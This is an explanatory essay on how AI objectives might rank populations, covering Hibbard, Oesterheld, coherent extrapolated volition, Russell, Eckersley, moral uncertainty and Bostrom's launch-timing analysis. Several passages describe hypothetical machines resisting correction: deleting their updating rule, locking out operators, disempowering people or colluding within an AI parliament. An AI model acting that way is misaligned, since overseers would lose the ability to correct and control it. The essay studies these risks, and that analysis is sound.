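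Hibbard therefore wants the machine to redefine its objective periodically, but this conflicts with maximising the objective it already has. Suppose a fourth person is about to be born with a score of 0.3. A plan would later raise that score to 0.6 but lower the average of the original three from 0.6 to 0.55. Once D includes the fourth person, the plan raises the overall average from about 0.53 to 0.56, so the machine will carry it out. But the plan lowers the value of the machine's present objective, which covers only the original three. A machine that predicts this has a reason to delete its updating rule or prevent the birth.

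The design makes updating part of the machine's definition, so the machine doesn't choose whether to do it. Hibbard recognises that this alone isn't enough, because the machine may calculate that removing the updates would serve its current objective. Stuart Armstrong calls one form of this problem "motivated value selection". Hibbard later proposes a self-modelling machine meant to avoid the conflict.

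The same conflict explains why he keeps people in D even after they have actually died. Each removal would change the objective that the machine's plans were meant to maximise, although it would not reward killing as long as the machine still counted deaths as zero when it made those plans.

Hibbard suggests that existing members decide who can join by reaching a consensus on who counts as human. They could admit beings created in new ways, such as digital minds, but they could also exclude them. If consensus means unanimity, one member's objection would be enough to exclude them.

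### A sum over everything that exists

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Caspar Oesterheld (2018) tries to define preference utilitarianism without starting from a list of people. He starts with a cellular automaton, a simple model of physics in which each cell of a grid is in one of a few states and a fixed rule updates the states at every time step. Nothing in the grid is labelled as a person. He calls any pattern on a finite set of cells a structure, so a person, a stone and half a stone would all be structures.

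To infer what a structure wants, Oesterheld imagines that somebody chose to put it there, and asks what that chooser was probably trying to achieve. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is a structure at a particular time step and u is a possible utility function. P(u) is the prior probability of u, which is higher for simpler functions. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would pick s, and P(s) is the overall probability of s.

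For example, suppose the chooser either wanted a warm room or didn't care about anything, with prior probabilities of 10% and 90%. If someone who wanted warmth would be 20 times as likely to choose a thermostat as someone who didn't care, the probability that the thermostat "wants" warmth rises to 69%. If someone who wanted warmth would be only half as likely as someone who didn't care to choose a stone, the probability that the stone "wants" warmth falls to about 5%.

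The value of a whole history h of the world is then

value = Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵤ P(u | s) × u(h)

The sums run over every time step i, every structure s that exists at that step, and every possible utility function u. Someone who lives longer therefore appears in more terms.

This makes the boundary problem a matter of degree rather than a question of which things count. Animals, machines and stones are all included, but Oesterheld expects meaningless structures to receive mostly constant utility functions, which give every history the same number. He considers these "don't care" functions irrelevant to decisions.

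That is true when both histories contain the same stone, but not when a machine could turn the stone into a person. If the person's utility would be 0.4, the change lowers the total when the stone's constant is 0.5 and raises it when the constant is 0. The constant therefore works like a critical level, and its value depends on prior probabilities that Oesterheld does not specify.

The sum also includes anything the machine creates, so the machine could raise it by filling the world with patterns whose preferences are easy to satisfy. Hibbard fixed D to prevent this. Overlapping structures are another difficulty. A patch of only 100 cells contains about 10³⁰ different sets of cells, and each set has a structure. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories.

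The sums can also be infinite, or depend on the order in which we add the terms. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.69, but the same terms add up to about 0.35 if we take two negative terms after each positive one. Oesterheld suggests subtracting one history's series from the other's, term by term, instead of comparing their totals. Like the overtaking criterion, this can rank some histories whose totals are both infinite, but the order of the terms can still matter. He says that histories this method can't rank are arguably incomparable or approximately equal.

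As it stands, the formula is incomputable even for a simulated grid. It also does not specify how to put different structures' utilities on a common scale.

### Extrapolating what people would want

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an idea of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a superintelligent machine would do what people now living would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would act only where most of them would agree, rather than averaging scores or adding up preferences. If they would all want to avoid extinction but would still disagree about pizza toppings, it would prevent extinction and do nothing about toppings. Yudkowsky does not recommend trying this with the first advanced AI anyone builds.

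The people now living include infants and members of uncontacted tribes. They don't include animals, aliens or the dead. Arbital gives three main reasons for leaving out animals:

1. We might be wrong to include them. If we are right, the humans would realise this on reflection and have the machine protect animals.
2. Animals with greatly enhanced minds might want terrible things, such as to rule over other suffering animals.
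3. People who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. It would be unfair to build in their view from the start when other people disagree.

Arbital concedes that the first two reasons would equally support extrapolating only the people who build the machine. Including everyone else might also be a mistake, and if it isn't, the builders would realise that on reflection. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third reason, which Arbital bases partly on the fact that animals can't sponsor the project or withdraw their support. Infants can't either, but Arbital includes them, partly because ignoring powerless living people would be unkind and partly because they will live in the future that the machine shapes.

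The alternative is to extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, including animals and digital minds. Its defenders argue that leaving animals out is like extrapolating only the wishes of men, or only those of the head of the company that builds the machine. They say we would not accept an assurance that such people would care about everyone else after enough thought, and that factory farming gives even less reason to trust humans to come to care about animals.

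This is a strong objection to relying on human goodwill, but it doesn't show that animals need a vote. A machine could give weight to a pig's suffering without working out what the pig would want if it were much more intelligent, which would also avoid Arbital's second worry. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that alignment must weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals, and treats the moral status of AI systems as an emerging issue.

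A machine that served whoever would exist after it acted could meet its objective by creating vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes. The wider proposal therefore counts only beings who exist when the machine makes each decision, and includes newcomers in later decisions. But existing beings then have a reason to prevent the creation of anyone whose wishes would conflict with theirs, as in Hibbard's design.

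A reader commenting on the Arbital page lists other ways to assign influence: by present power, equally among everyone who has ever lived, or among the people who would have existed in future generations. The reader doubts that any of these is obvious enough to settle the argument. Giving every living person equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

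Including everyone can also be dangerous if the method of combining their wishes is a bad one. One method has people's representatives bargain, and makes a randomly chosen person dictator if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in this. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If any of the others would create a good future for all, the fallback is worth this much to an ordinary person:

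0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

Getting nothing is worth 0 to the 99%, which is better for them than risking the fallback, so they would give up the whole future to avoid that risk. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out using a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining.

Yudkowsky also worries that most people might, even on reflection, accept a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. Arbital suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to decide whether they would approve the result. If they would reject it, the machine would extrapolate everyone's wishes again, leaving out any part of a person that would disregard others if it had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the machine would shut down.

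Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, replaces membership with degrees of connection. An agent multiplies each entity's wellbeing by how closely that entity is connected to the agent's own pattern of information, then adds up the results. Suppose an AI has a connection of 1 to itself, 0.9 to a recent copy and 0.2 to a person it has worked with, and each has a wellbeing of 10. The sum is 10 + 9 + 2 = 21. Hendrycks hopes that long shared histories will make human flourishing part of an AI's own self-interest. Taken at face value, the formula also favors making copies, since another close copy with the same wellbeing would add 9, while another such person would add only 2.

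### Russell on serving many people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell also wants machines to serve human preferences, but he would not give them a fixed objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the simplest version, called an assistance game, one person knows what they want, and the machine has to help them while learning what they want.

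Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, treats decisions that affect several people as an open research problem. The issues he lists are the preferences of evil individuals, preferences for having more than others, and the difficulty of comparing one person's preferences with another's. He also asks whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average over time, and warns that the machine might gradually mould people into wanting what is easy to provide. Hibbard tries to solve these last two problems by having present values judge the future. Russell's list does not include changes in the number of people, although Hibbard reports that Russell's book *Human Compatible* addresses them.

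Slides from a talk by Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), begin with Harsanyi's weighted sum, which applies when everyone has the same beliefs about the future. When beliefs differ, a result by Critch, Russell and Desai has the machine give more weight to people whose predictions turn out correct. Suppose Ann puts the chance of rain at 80% and Bob puts it at 20%. Both can gladly accept a machine that favours Ann if it rains and Bob if it doesn't. If they start with equal weights and it rains, Ann's weight becomes four times Bob's. The result applies to a fixed group of people who can make predictions, so it offers no way to weight someone who may never exist.

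### How developers train present models

Developers don't give current language models an objective of any of these kinds. *Position* (2026) identifies reinforcement learning from human feedback as the dominant method. People compare possible answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers of that kind. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes another approach, in which an AI critic revises a model's answers according to written general principles. Assistance games are further from practical use. *Assistance Zero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, notes that researchers had explored them only in simple settings, and tries to extend them to more complex ones.

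Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers who train models on human feedback typically aggregate the preferences of many people. But those people judge answers rather than whole futures, and the training data doesn't list everyone whose welfare counts. A model could learn to give answers about family size or extinction that raters like without acquiring a definite rule for ranking populations.

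Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that pooled preferences may not track welfare or what is morally acceptable. They want each AI system to follow norms suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. *Position* also rejects aggregated preferences as the target, and argues for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and the law. Neither approach requires a machine to maximise everyone's welfare. But negotiated norms depend on who takes part, and neither animals nor people who don't yet exist can negotiate for themselves.

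## Whether a machine should rank every pair of outcomes

A machine that gives every future a number, as Hibbard's does, ranks every pair of futures. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that no system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should do this. His examples include weapons that trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, and programs that allocate doctors' time and so affect how long and how well people live and whether they have children.

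Arrhenius's impossibility theorems show that any complete, transitive ranking of populations, including a machine's, breaks at least one condition that most people find compelling. We could accept one of the unwelcome implications, as Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. But Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so deeply about which implication to accept. He also thinks the problem can't wait for more powerful systems, because the same conflicts already arise in small decisions by bureaucracies, whose staff may be slow to question the software that advises them.

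### Why learning from people does not help

Eckersley argues that a network that gives each outcome a single score has a complete ranking, even if it learned the scores from people's judgements instead of a rule its developer chose. Such a network would have to rank the four populations from the proof of Arrhenius's second theorem: Start (1,000 people at 100), Expanded (1,000 at 101 and 99,000 at 1), Levelled (100,000 at 2) and Raised (100,000 at 3).

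Someone comparing the four outcomes two at a time might prefer Expanded to Start, Levelled to Expanded, Raised to Levelled, and Start to Raised. No set of scores fits all four answers, because Start would have to score higher than itself. The network's scores must fail to match at least one answer, and which one may depend on something arbitrary, such as how often each question came up in training.

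Eckersley adds that current methods misinterpret people who decline to choose. These methods treat the refusal either as no information or as a sign that the options are nearly equal, when the person may be torn between aims that can't be traded off.

This shows that a learned ranking can't satisfy every judgement, but the ranking could still be correct. If the total view is correct, the person was wrong to prefer Start to Raised, and a network that overrode that answer would be right. The argument for leaving pairs unranked therefore works only if we have no good reason to give up one answer rather than another.

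### Leaving some pairs unranked

Eckersley's first alternative is an incomplete ranking. He proves that if several conditions together produce a cycle, an incomplete ranking must leave at least two of the required comparisons undecided.

Suppose only the comparison between Start and Expanded were open. The other three conditions and transitivity would still make Start better than Expanded, as in Arrhenius's proof, so that comparison would not be open. The same reasoning applies to any other single comparison we try to leave open.

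A critical range from 0 to 4 leaves two pairs of outcomes unranked, the fewest possible. The table gives each population's value at the two ends of the range.

| Population | Critical level 0 | Critical level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 96,000 |
| Expanded | 200,000 | −200,000 |
| Levelled | 200,000 | −200,000 |
| Raised | 300,000 | −100,000 |

Expanded and Levelled are equally good, and Raised is better than both. But the two ends differ on whether Start is better than Expanded and whether it is better than Raised.

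A complete ranking can contradict only one of the four intuitions, while an incomplete ranking must leave at least two unconfirmed. The incomplete ranking is better only if giving no verdict is better than giving a wrong one, which depends on what the machine does next.

### Spreading probability over complete rankings

In Eckersley's second alternative, the machine assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. It might assign a 70% probability to one outcome being better than another and 30% to the reverse. He proves that if n conditions form a cycle, at least one of them has a probability of at least 1/n of being violated.

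Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n conditions. If we add up the probabilities that each condition is violated, we therefore count each ranking's probability at least once, so the sum is at least 1. This means at least one condition has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

With four conditions, the limit is 25%. A machine reaches it by dividing its confidence equally among four rankings that each violate a different condition:

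| Ranking, best first | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Raised, Levelled, Expanded, Start | Quality |
| Start, Raised, Levelled, Expanded | Dominance Addition |
| Expanded, Start, Raised, Levelled | Inequality Aversion |
| Levelled, Expanded, Start, Raised | Egalitarian Dominance |

Hardly anyone would give the last ranking a probability of 25%, since it puts 100,000 people at 2 above the same number at 3. If we rule it out, one of the other three conditions must have at least a one in three chance of being violated.

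The machine still needs a rule for acting on these probabilities. If it always swaps one population for another that is probably better, it will go in a circle, because three of the four rankings put Expanded above Start, three put Levelled above Expanded, three put Raised above Levelled, and three put Start above Raised. Eckersley's suggested rule avoids this when all four populations are available at once. Under that rule, the machine takes the option most likely to be best if that option leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise requests supervision. Here each population has a 25% chance of being best, so the machine requests supervision.

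### When neither option is better

Eckersley lists several things a machine could do when it can't compare its options: nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research that might settle the question. He considers none of them ideal. Doing nothing also has consequences. If a hospital's software can't rank funding fertility treatment against extending existing patients' lives, and so spends nothing, both groups lose. Asking a person is safer, but that person may have the same conflicting intuitions.

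A machine that is allowed to choose either option can also end up with a worse result over several choices. Suppose a machine with a critical range from 0 to 4 is revising plans for a settlement that nobody lives in yet.

1. In the first plan, Ann will live there alone at 20.
2. The second plan puts Ann at 19 and adds Ben at 2. The values are 20 and 21 if the critical level is 0, and 16 and 13 if it is 4, so neither plan is better and the machine may switch.
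3. The third plan leaves Ann at 19 and drops Ben. The values of the second and third plans are 21 and 19 at a critical level of 0, and 13 and 15 at 4, so the machine may switch again.

Ann has lost one unit of welfare and nobody has gained anything. A machine with a single critical level could not make both switches. Each switch would have to be at least as good as staying put, so the third plan would have to be at least as good as the first, but it is worse at every critical level.

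Coherence arguments for a complete ranking rely on cases like this one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness, so it can't show that a rational agent must have complete preferences. Defenders of completeness argue that an agent with incomplete preferences is open to avoidable losses. But the machine in the example didn't have to switch plans. An agent with circular preferences wants to make every swap in the circle, but one with incomplete preferences can refuse any plan that is worse than one it has already turned down. The machine would then stop at the second plan or go back to the first.

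Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and propose building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. They add that expected utility theory places no limits on which preferences are acceptable. A machine could therefore consistently rank torment above happiness and still meet the theory's requirements for coherence.

Refusing any plan worse than one turned down earlier makes a machine harder to predict and check. Two machines with the same values and options may act differently because they have turned down different plans. The rule also gradually fills the gaps in a machine's ranking. If the machine turns down a plan that adds someone at welfare level 3, it can no longer accept an otherwise identical plan that adds someone at 2, so for that choice it behaves as if its critical level were at least 3. Coherence therefore gives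 a designer a practical reason to prefer a complete ranking, but it doesn't show that a machine with gaps must end up worse off.

### Does uncertainty make a machine less dangerous?

Eckersley has a further reason for wanting machines to be uncertain. AI safety researchers worry about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to adopt the same sub-goals, such as stopping other people from interfering. He offers two conjectures about it:

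- Totalitarian convergence: powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases.
- Pluralistic non-convergence: powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

He proves neither claim. He supports them by arguing that an agent unsure of what is right has more reason to tolerate others, and that totalitarian politics has often rested on moral certainty.

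The second conjecture conflicts with the first if the machine deals with its uncertainty by maximising expected value. Suppose it is 70% confident in an objective u₁ and 30% confident in u₂, and can learn nothing more about which is right. It will then act exactly as if it were certain of the single objective

0.7u₁ + 0.3u₂

If that objective is open-ended, the machine will disempower people, according to the first conjecture. So the second conjecture can hold only for machines that treat uncertainty differently.

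An incomplete ranking doesn't guarantee safety either. All the critical levels in a range give the same ranking when the population is fixed, so a machine with a critical range would rank locking out its operators as better if doing so made the same people slightly better off. The exception in the second conjecture is also broad, since anyone who can switch a machine off threatens almost every objective it might have. Uncertainty gives a machine a clearer reason to leave people in charge when it expects to learn from them, as in Russell's assistance games. That reason disappears if the correct ranking is unknowable, a possibility Eckersley's framework allows.

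### Expected value across moral theories

Another way to handle disagreement is to treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about the weather. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord calculate an option's value by multiplying its value under each moral theory by one's confidence in that theory, then adding the results. They prefer this to following the theory one finds most likely, because someone whose favourite theory has a probability of only 10% could follow it while being 90% sure that another option is much better.

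The method needs a common scale for different theories. Greaves and Ord compare four people at an average of 50, with a total of 200, and 16 people at an average of 25, with a total of 400. If we have equal confidence in the total and average views and use these numbers as they stand, the larger population is better by

½ × (400 − 200) + ½ × (25 − 50) = 87.5

Multiplying all of the average view's values by a million doesn't change how it ranks populations, but it makes the smaller population come out far ahead when we combine the theories. One remedy is to find a value that the theories share. For example, the total view and a view that counts only present people might give the same value to a unit of welfare for someone alive now. Another remedy is to rescale the theories so that the values of each vary by the same amount.

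However we weigh a unit of total welfare against a unit of average welfare, the total view dominates when the population is large enough. Suppose N people each have a welfare of 8 and we can add one more person with a welfare of 3. The total rises by 3 whatever N is, while the average falls by 5/(N + 1). If the two units count equally, someone with 1% confidence in the total view and 99% in the average view should favour the addition once N exceeds 164. If a unit of average welfare counts a million times as much, the threshold rises to about 165 million, which is far below the number of people alive today.

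Greaves and Ord show that the total view likewise outweighs variable-value and several person-affecting views. Suppose humanity could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Each settlement would have a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life, and the project would lower present people's quality of life by 10% for a century. If the theories agree about the value of present people's welfare, the benefit on the total view is 100 million times the loss on a person-affecting view. Even very slight confidence in the total view would then be enough to favor settlement.

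Strictly, the winner is a critical-level view, whose level is the average of the levels one takes seriously, weighted by one's confidence in each. With 40% confidence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 10, the effective level is 2. A large population of people at welfare level 1 would then count against an option instead of for it. The method therefore leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion with lives just above the effective level. Its ranking is also complete, so Arrhenius's theorems apply to it. Greaves and Ord set incomplete rankings aside, so their result doesn't cover someone who takes critical ranges seriously.

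Many people will see this result as a reason to reject the method. Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that the method lets theories with enormous stakes dominate, however unlikely they are. Capping the value each theory can assign doesn't help, because anyone with some confidence in the total view has some confidence in a theory without a cap. Rescaling the theories prevents domination, but Baker thinks it makes the method too insensitive to how much is really at stake.

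*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) defends decision rules that don't let tiny chances of enormous value outweigh everything else. Such a rule would stop a theory with a one in a billion chance of being true from determining the choice. It would do less to limit the influence of the total view, which Greaves and Ord think an honest enquirer should probably give at least a 1% chance of being true. They compare acting on that probability to insuring a house, not to handing one's wallet to a mugger who promises an astronomical reward. The comparison is fair for a choice about one more happy person, but weaker for the version of the Repugnant Conclusion that follows from any confidence above zero in the total view. Greaves and Ord consider that conclusion a much better reason to modify the method.

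### A moral parliament

In a moral parliament, each theory has delegates who vote on what to do, so a theory can't win merely because it assigns enormous stakes to the choice. Suppose the total view, the average view and a critical-level view with a level of 2 have one delegate each, and the delegates vote on our three futures. The total view ranks these C, B, A, the average view ranks them A, B, C, and the critical-level view ranks B first, with A and C tied.

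B beats both A and C by two votes to one, because only the average delegate prefers A to B and only the total delegate prefers C to B. The parliament therefore settles on B as a compromise, though only one delegate ranks it first.

Eckersley objects that a parliament doesn't escape the impossibility theorems. For example, if the four rankings that each violate one condition had one delegate apiece, the parliament would vote three to one for Expanded over Start, Levelled over Expanded, Raised over Levelled, and Start over Raised. Even requiring a three-quarters majority would not prevent this cycle.

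*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) proposes a parliament of AI systems that can act only when a high proportion of members agree. This is meant to guard against the risk that a single powerful system might change its values after encountering an argument that evolution, not moral truth, explains them. Systems with different outlooks are less likely to be persuaded by the same argument. In a simple version, one copy of a language model would reason as a utilitarian, another as a believer in absolute duties and a third as a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers could then test whether all three would vote to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget.

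Such a parliament will mostly err by failing to act, and Dale and Saad regard those errors as correctable, since the overseers can update its members. But for our three futures, a unanimity rule keeps whichever future is the default, because each change has at least one delegate against it, so whoever sets the default makes the decision. Dale and Saad also warn that members might collude or talk one another into the same mistake if they debate before voting, but can't strike bargains if they vote separately.

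### Living every life in turn

The last proposal uses a person's own choices instead of theories. *Aggregative principles of social justice* describes the principle "Live Every Life Once", under which a planner should choose as a self-interested person would if they were going to live everyone's life, one after another, perhaps losing their memory in between. This person is certain to live every life, unlike Harsanyi's observer, who faces a lottery over lives. MacAskill has used "Live Every Life Once" to argue for concern about future generations, and Crisp traces it to the philosopher C. I. Lewis.

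*Aggregative principles approximate utilitarian principles* proves that the principle agrees with the total view if the person adds up the value of successive lives. But real people don't value their lives that way. They prefer improvement to decline, so the order of the lives matters. Variety matters too, since they would rather read *Moby Dick* and then *Oliver Twist* than read either book twice, although they may also value some kinds of constancy, such as staying married to the same person.

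People also tend to care less about the distant future. If the person discounts it by 1% a year and each life lasts 80 years, the second life counts 45% as much as the first, and the tenth counts less than a thousandth as much. When the lives come in order of birth, the principle favours earlier generations, which is the opposite of what MacAskill wanted from it. One could require the person not to discount, but the machine would then be following a theory of how people ought to choose rather than how they do choose.

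The formal version assumes that the same people exist in every outcome, so it doesn't yet cover the choices on which the total and average views disagree. Informally, we can ask whether someone would rather live a longer sequence of modest lives or a shorter sequence of excellent ones. A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety* expects most people's answers to fall between the two views, but closer to the total view. The post suggests that memory loss makes adding up welfare less attractive, because we might repeat the same experiences without knowing it. A musician who wrote a song, forgot it and wrote it again would not seem to have achieved twice as much.

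A more basic objection is that different people's lives are not stages of one life. *Separateness of persons*, an article about objections to utilitarianism, explains that someone who suffers now for a greater benefit later is compensated, but someone who suffers for another person's benefit is not. The imagined planner receives every benefit and so is always compensated. Utilitarians can reply that everyone in need is a separate individual with an equal claim to help. This supports counting everyone, but it doesn't show that we should weigh different people's interests as one person weighs the parts of a life.

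The principle doesn't guarantee a complete ranking either. Someone who would choose Haydn's life over any number of days as an oyster would give the machine a lexical rule, while someone who would give up Haydn's life for enough of those days would give it something closer to the total view. A third person might be unable to choose between Haydn's life and a million years as an oyster, even if the oyster's life were a day longer. A machine that copied that person's preferences would have the same gap in its ranking.

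## What the choice of rule changes in climate policy, extinction risk and digital minds

Disagreements about how to rank populations affect a decision only if the rules lead to different choices. In climate policy, they often lead to the same one. Their results differ much more for human extinction, and in some cases involving digital minds, most of the rules lead to the same conclusion, which many people would reject.

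### Climate policy

Arrhenius and colleagues doubt that climate policy has to wait until we settle whether to judge outcomes by total or average wellbeing. Two rules can value the options very differently and still rank the same one first. Suppose the total view ranks cutting carbon emissions by 90% far below cutting them by 100%, while the average view ranks it only slightly below. Both views recommend cutting emissions completely, and we can see this without putting them on a common scale.

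Their more realistic example is a programme in developing countries that educates girls and raises women's status. Some women then choose to have fewer children, so some people who would have had good lives this century are never born. But the programme also speeds up development and limits climate change, which could allow more people to live later, and to live better. The populations in this invented version are in billions.

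| Option | This century | Later | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10 at 5 | 20 at 6 | 170 | 5.7 |
| Programme with large later benefits | 9 at 5.5 | 23 at 7 | 210.5 | 6.6 |
| Programme with no later benefits | 9 at 5.5 | 20 at 6 | 169.5 | 5.8 |

If the later benefits are large, the programme is better on both views. Without them, it raises the average but slightly lowers the sum. A critical level above 0.5 would favour the programme with or without these benefits. Whether the rules agree therefore depends on facts about the economy and the climate as well as on the rules themselves.

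Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, report that climate modelling by Scovronick and others supports much stronger cuts in emissions than business as usual, whether the aim is total or average welfare. The best size of cut can still depend on the rule. Arrhenius and colleagues acknowledge that this matters to a politician who has to trade climate policy against health care or taxes, and so needs to know how much worse a 95% cut would be than a full one.

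Arrhenius and colleagues also argue that policy needs a ranking only of populations that could really occur. They suggest a limit as high as 10⁵⁸ lives, an estimate of how many simulated human lives the energy in the universe could support. A rule that added up welfare below that limit and left larger populations unranked would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which concerns populations of any size. But the gain is small because the limit is so high. Ten billion excellent lives would still rank below a few trillion lives at 1% of their welfare, the sort of comparison that made people reject the total view.

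Animals are a likely exception to the agreement. Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that changing conditions affect the number of wild animals more than how well each one lives. If a warmer climate produced more insects with slightly positive welfare, total welfare would rise and average welfare would probably fall. Kuruc and colleagues note that if the lives of factory-farmed animals are worse than nothing, having fewer of these animals would raise both the total and the average.

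### How economists evaluate a change in population

Kuruc and colleagues begin with China's Great Leap Forward, which, according to the economist Angus Deaton, killed about 35 million people and prevented perhaps 40 million births. Economists have standard methods for valuing the deaths, but whether the missing births add to the loss depends on the aggregation rule.

Looking for policies that benefit some people and harm nobody gives little guidance when populations vary, so it does little to avoid the need to choose a rule. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt distinguished two versions of this test. The first compares only people who exist under both policies, which leaves out nearly everyone in the distant future, since almost any policy changes who is conceived. The second counts never existing as a loss for someone who would have had a good life, so almost every policy harms somebody.

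The approach that Kuruc and colleagues recommend is to see whether a policy does well under many rules. Ignoring inequality, we can write most of these rules as

value = g(n) × (average welfare − c)

where n is the number of people, g is the multiplier from the variable-value views and c is a critical level. With c at zero, a constant g gives the average view and g(n) = n gives the total view. An economist can vary g and c and report which settings favour each policy.

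Surprisingly, total and average welfare can both favor slower population decline. Kuruc and colleagues show this for a society where life gets steadily better while the population shrinks. Suppose welfare per person starts at 1 and rises by 1% a year, and we add up welfare over every year of the society's future, counting the first year's total as 1.

| Change in welfare | Population decline | Sum | Average |
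|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 1% a year | 2% a year | 98 | 1.96 |
| Rises 1% a year | 1.5% a year | 194 | 2.91 |
| Falls 1% a year | 2% a year | 34 | 0.67 |
| Falls 1% a year | 1.5% a year | 40 | 0.60 |

When life is improving, slower population decline raises both total and average welfare because a larger share of people live in the better, later years. When life is getting worse, it raises the total but lowers the average. The claim that both rise also assumes that extra people don't reduce anyone's welfare. Kuruc and colleagues think the evidence suggests that larger populations tend to increase economic growth, but they acknowledge that the rules disagree if crowding makes people poorer.

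### The stakes of extinction

Suppose a government can either lower the risk of human extinction by one in a million or raise the welfare of each of the 8 billion people alive today by 0.01 units. The 100 billion people who have lived so far have an average welfare of 4, future people would have an average of 8, and the risk of extinction is about 10%. If humanity went extinct, people now alive would each lose 4 units of welfare. The calculations for the first two views in the table leave out that loss because it is small compared with the loss of future lives.

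| View and unit of measurement | Future lives at stake | Value of lowering the risk | Value of helping people now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (units of welfare) | 1 trillion | 8 million | 80 million |
| Total (units of welfare) | 100 trillion | 800 million | 80 million |
| Average (millionths of a unit) | 1 trillion | 3.6 | 145 |
| Average (millionths of a unit) | 100 trillion | 4.0 | 81 |
| Existing people only (units of welfare) | Any number | 32,000 | 80 million |

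On the total view, multiplying the number of future lives by 100 makes lowering the risk 100 times as valuable, which reverses the ranking. On the average view, the same change barely affects the value of lowering the risk, because the average can't rise above 8 however many people live at 8. If only existing people count, the number of future lives doesn't matter.

A variable-value view resembles the total view until its multiplier levels off. Under a critical-level view, future lives can count against survival, because a trillion lives at 8 have a value of minus 2 trillion if the critical level is 10. If a critical range includes 8, adding those lives makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

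The average view can also favour extinction. Kuruc and colleagues observe that it ranks a single excellent generation above a long history of generations that are very slightly worse off. This objection applies even if life is improving and the average view therefore supports survival in practice.

Despite these differences, Kuruc and colleagues cite Ord's argument that a wide range of rules supports reducing extinction risk, though they add that Méjean and others found somewhat less agreement. Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that economic growth and human development might reduce the risk almost as effectively as projects designed only for that purpose, such as deflecting asteroids. Both the total and the average view would then support development. This is plausible, but it doesn't help when reducing the risk requires people now alive to give up something they want.

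### When to build superintelligence

Advanced AI might present that sort of choice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing as Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best for people now alive to launch an AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

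(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success would extend life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would fall to a third.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research is reducing the risk. About 2.5% of people die during each year of delay. If the risk is 20% now and would fall to 15% in a year, each person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 80% to about 83%. If the risk would fall only to 19%, the chance drops to about 79%. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. Giving extra weight to worse-off people tends to shorten the delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

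Counting future people can reverse these answers. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk, and that waiting ten years would lower it to 19%. About 22% of people now alive would die during the wait. Each person can expect 1,120 more years of life with a launch now and about 890 with a launch in ten years, so waiting loses about 1.8 trillion expected years across 8 billion people. But waiting also raises the chance that later generations will exist by one percentage point. If those people would each live for 1,400 years and every year of life counts equally, waiting is better once there would be more than about 130 billion of them.

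Bostrom cites his earlier finding that even very long delays can be best if we count future people and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left that analysis for later work, which might never get done. The paper also leaves out digital minds with moral status, and Bostrom says it does not by itself support any particular policy.

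In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom thinks these qualifications don't excuse the paper's focus on existing people, because an author is responsible for which question gets answered first. He also doubts that the calculation reflects what existing people want. Many care about future generations, and few would accept a high risk of everyone's death in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched such a system. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper defends the person-affecting calculation as one part of a more complex view, or one group of delegates in a moral parliament. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but it leaves open how much weight the result should have.

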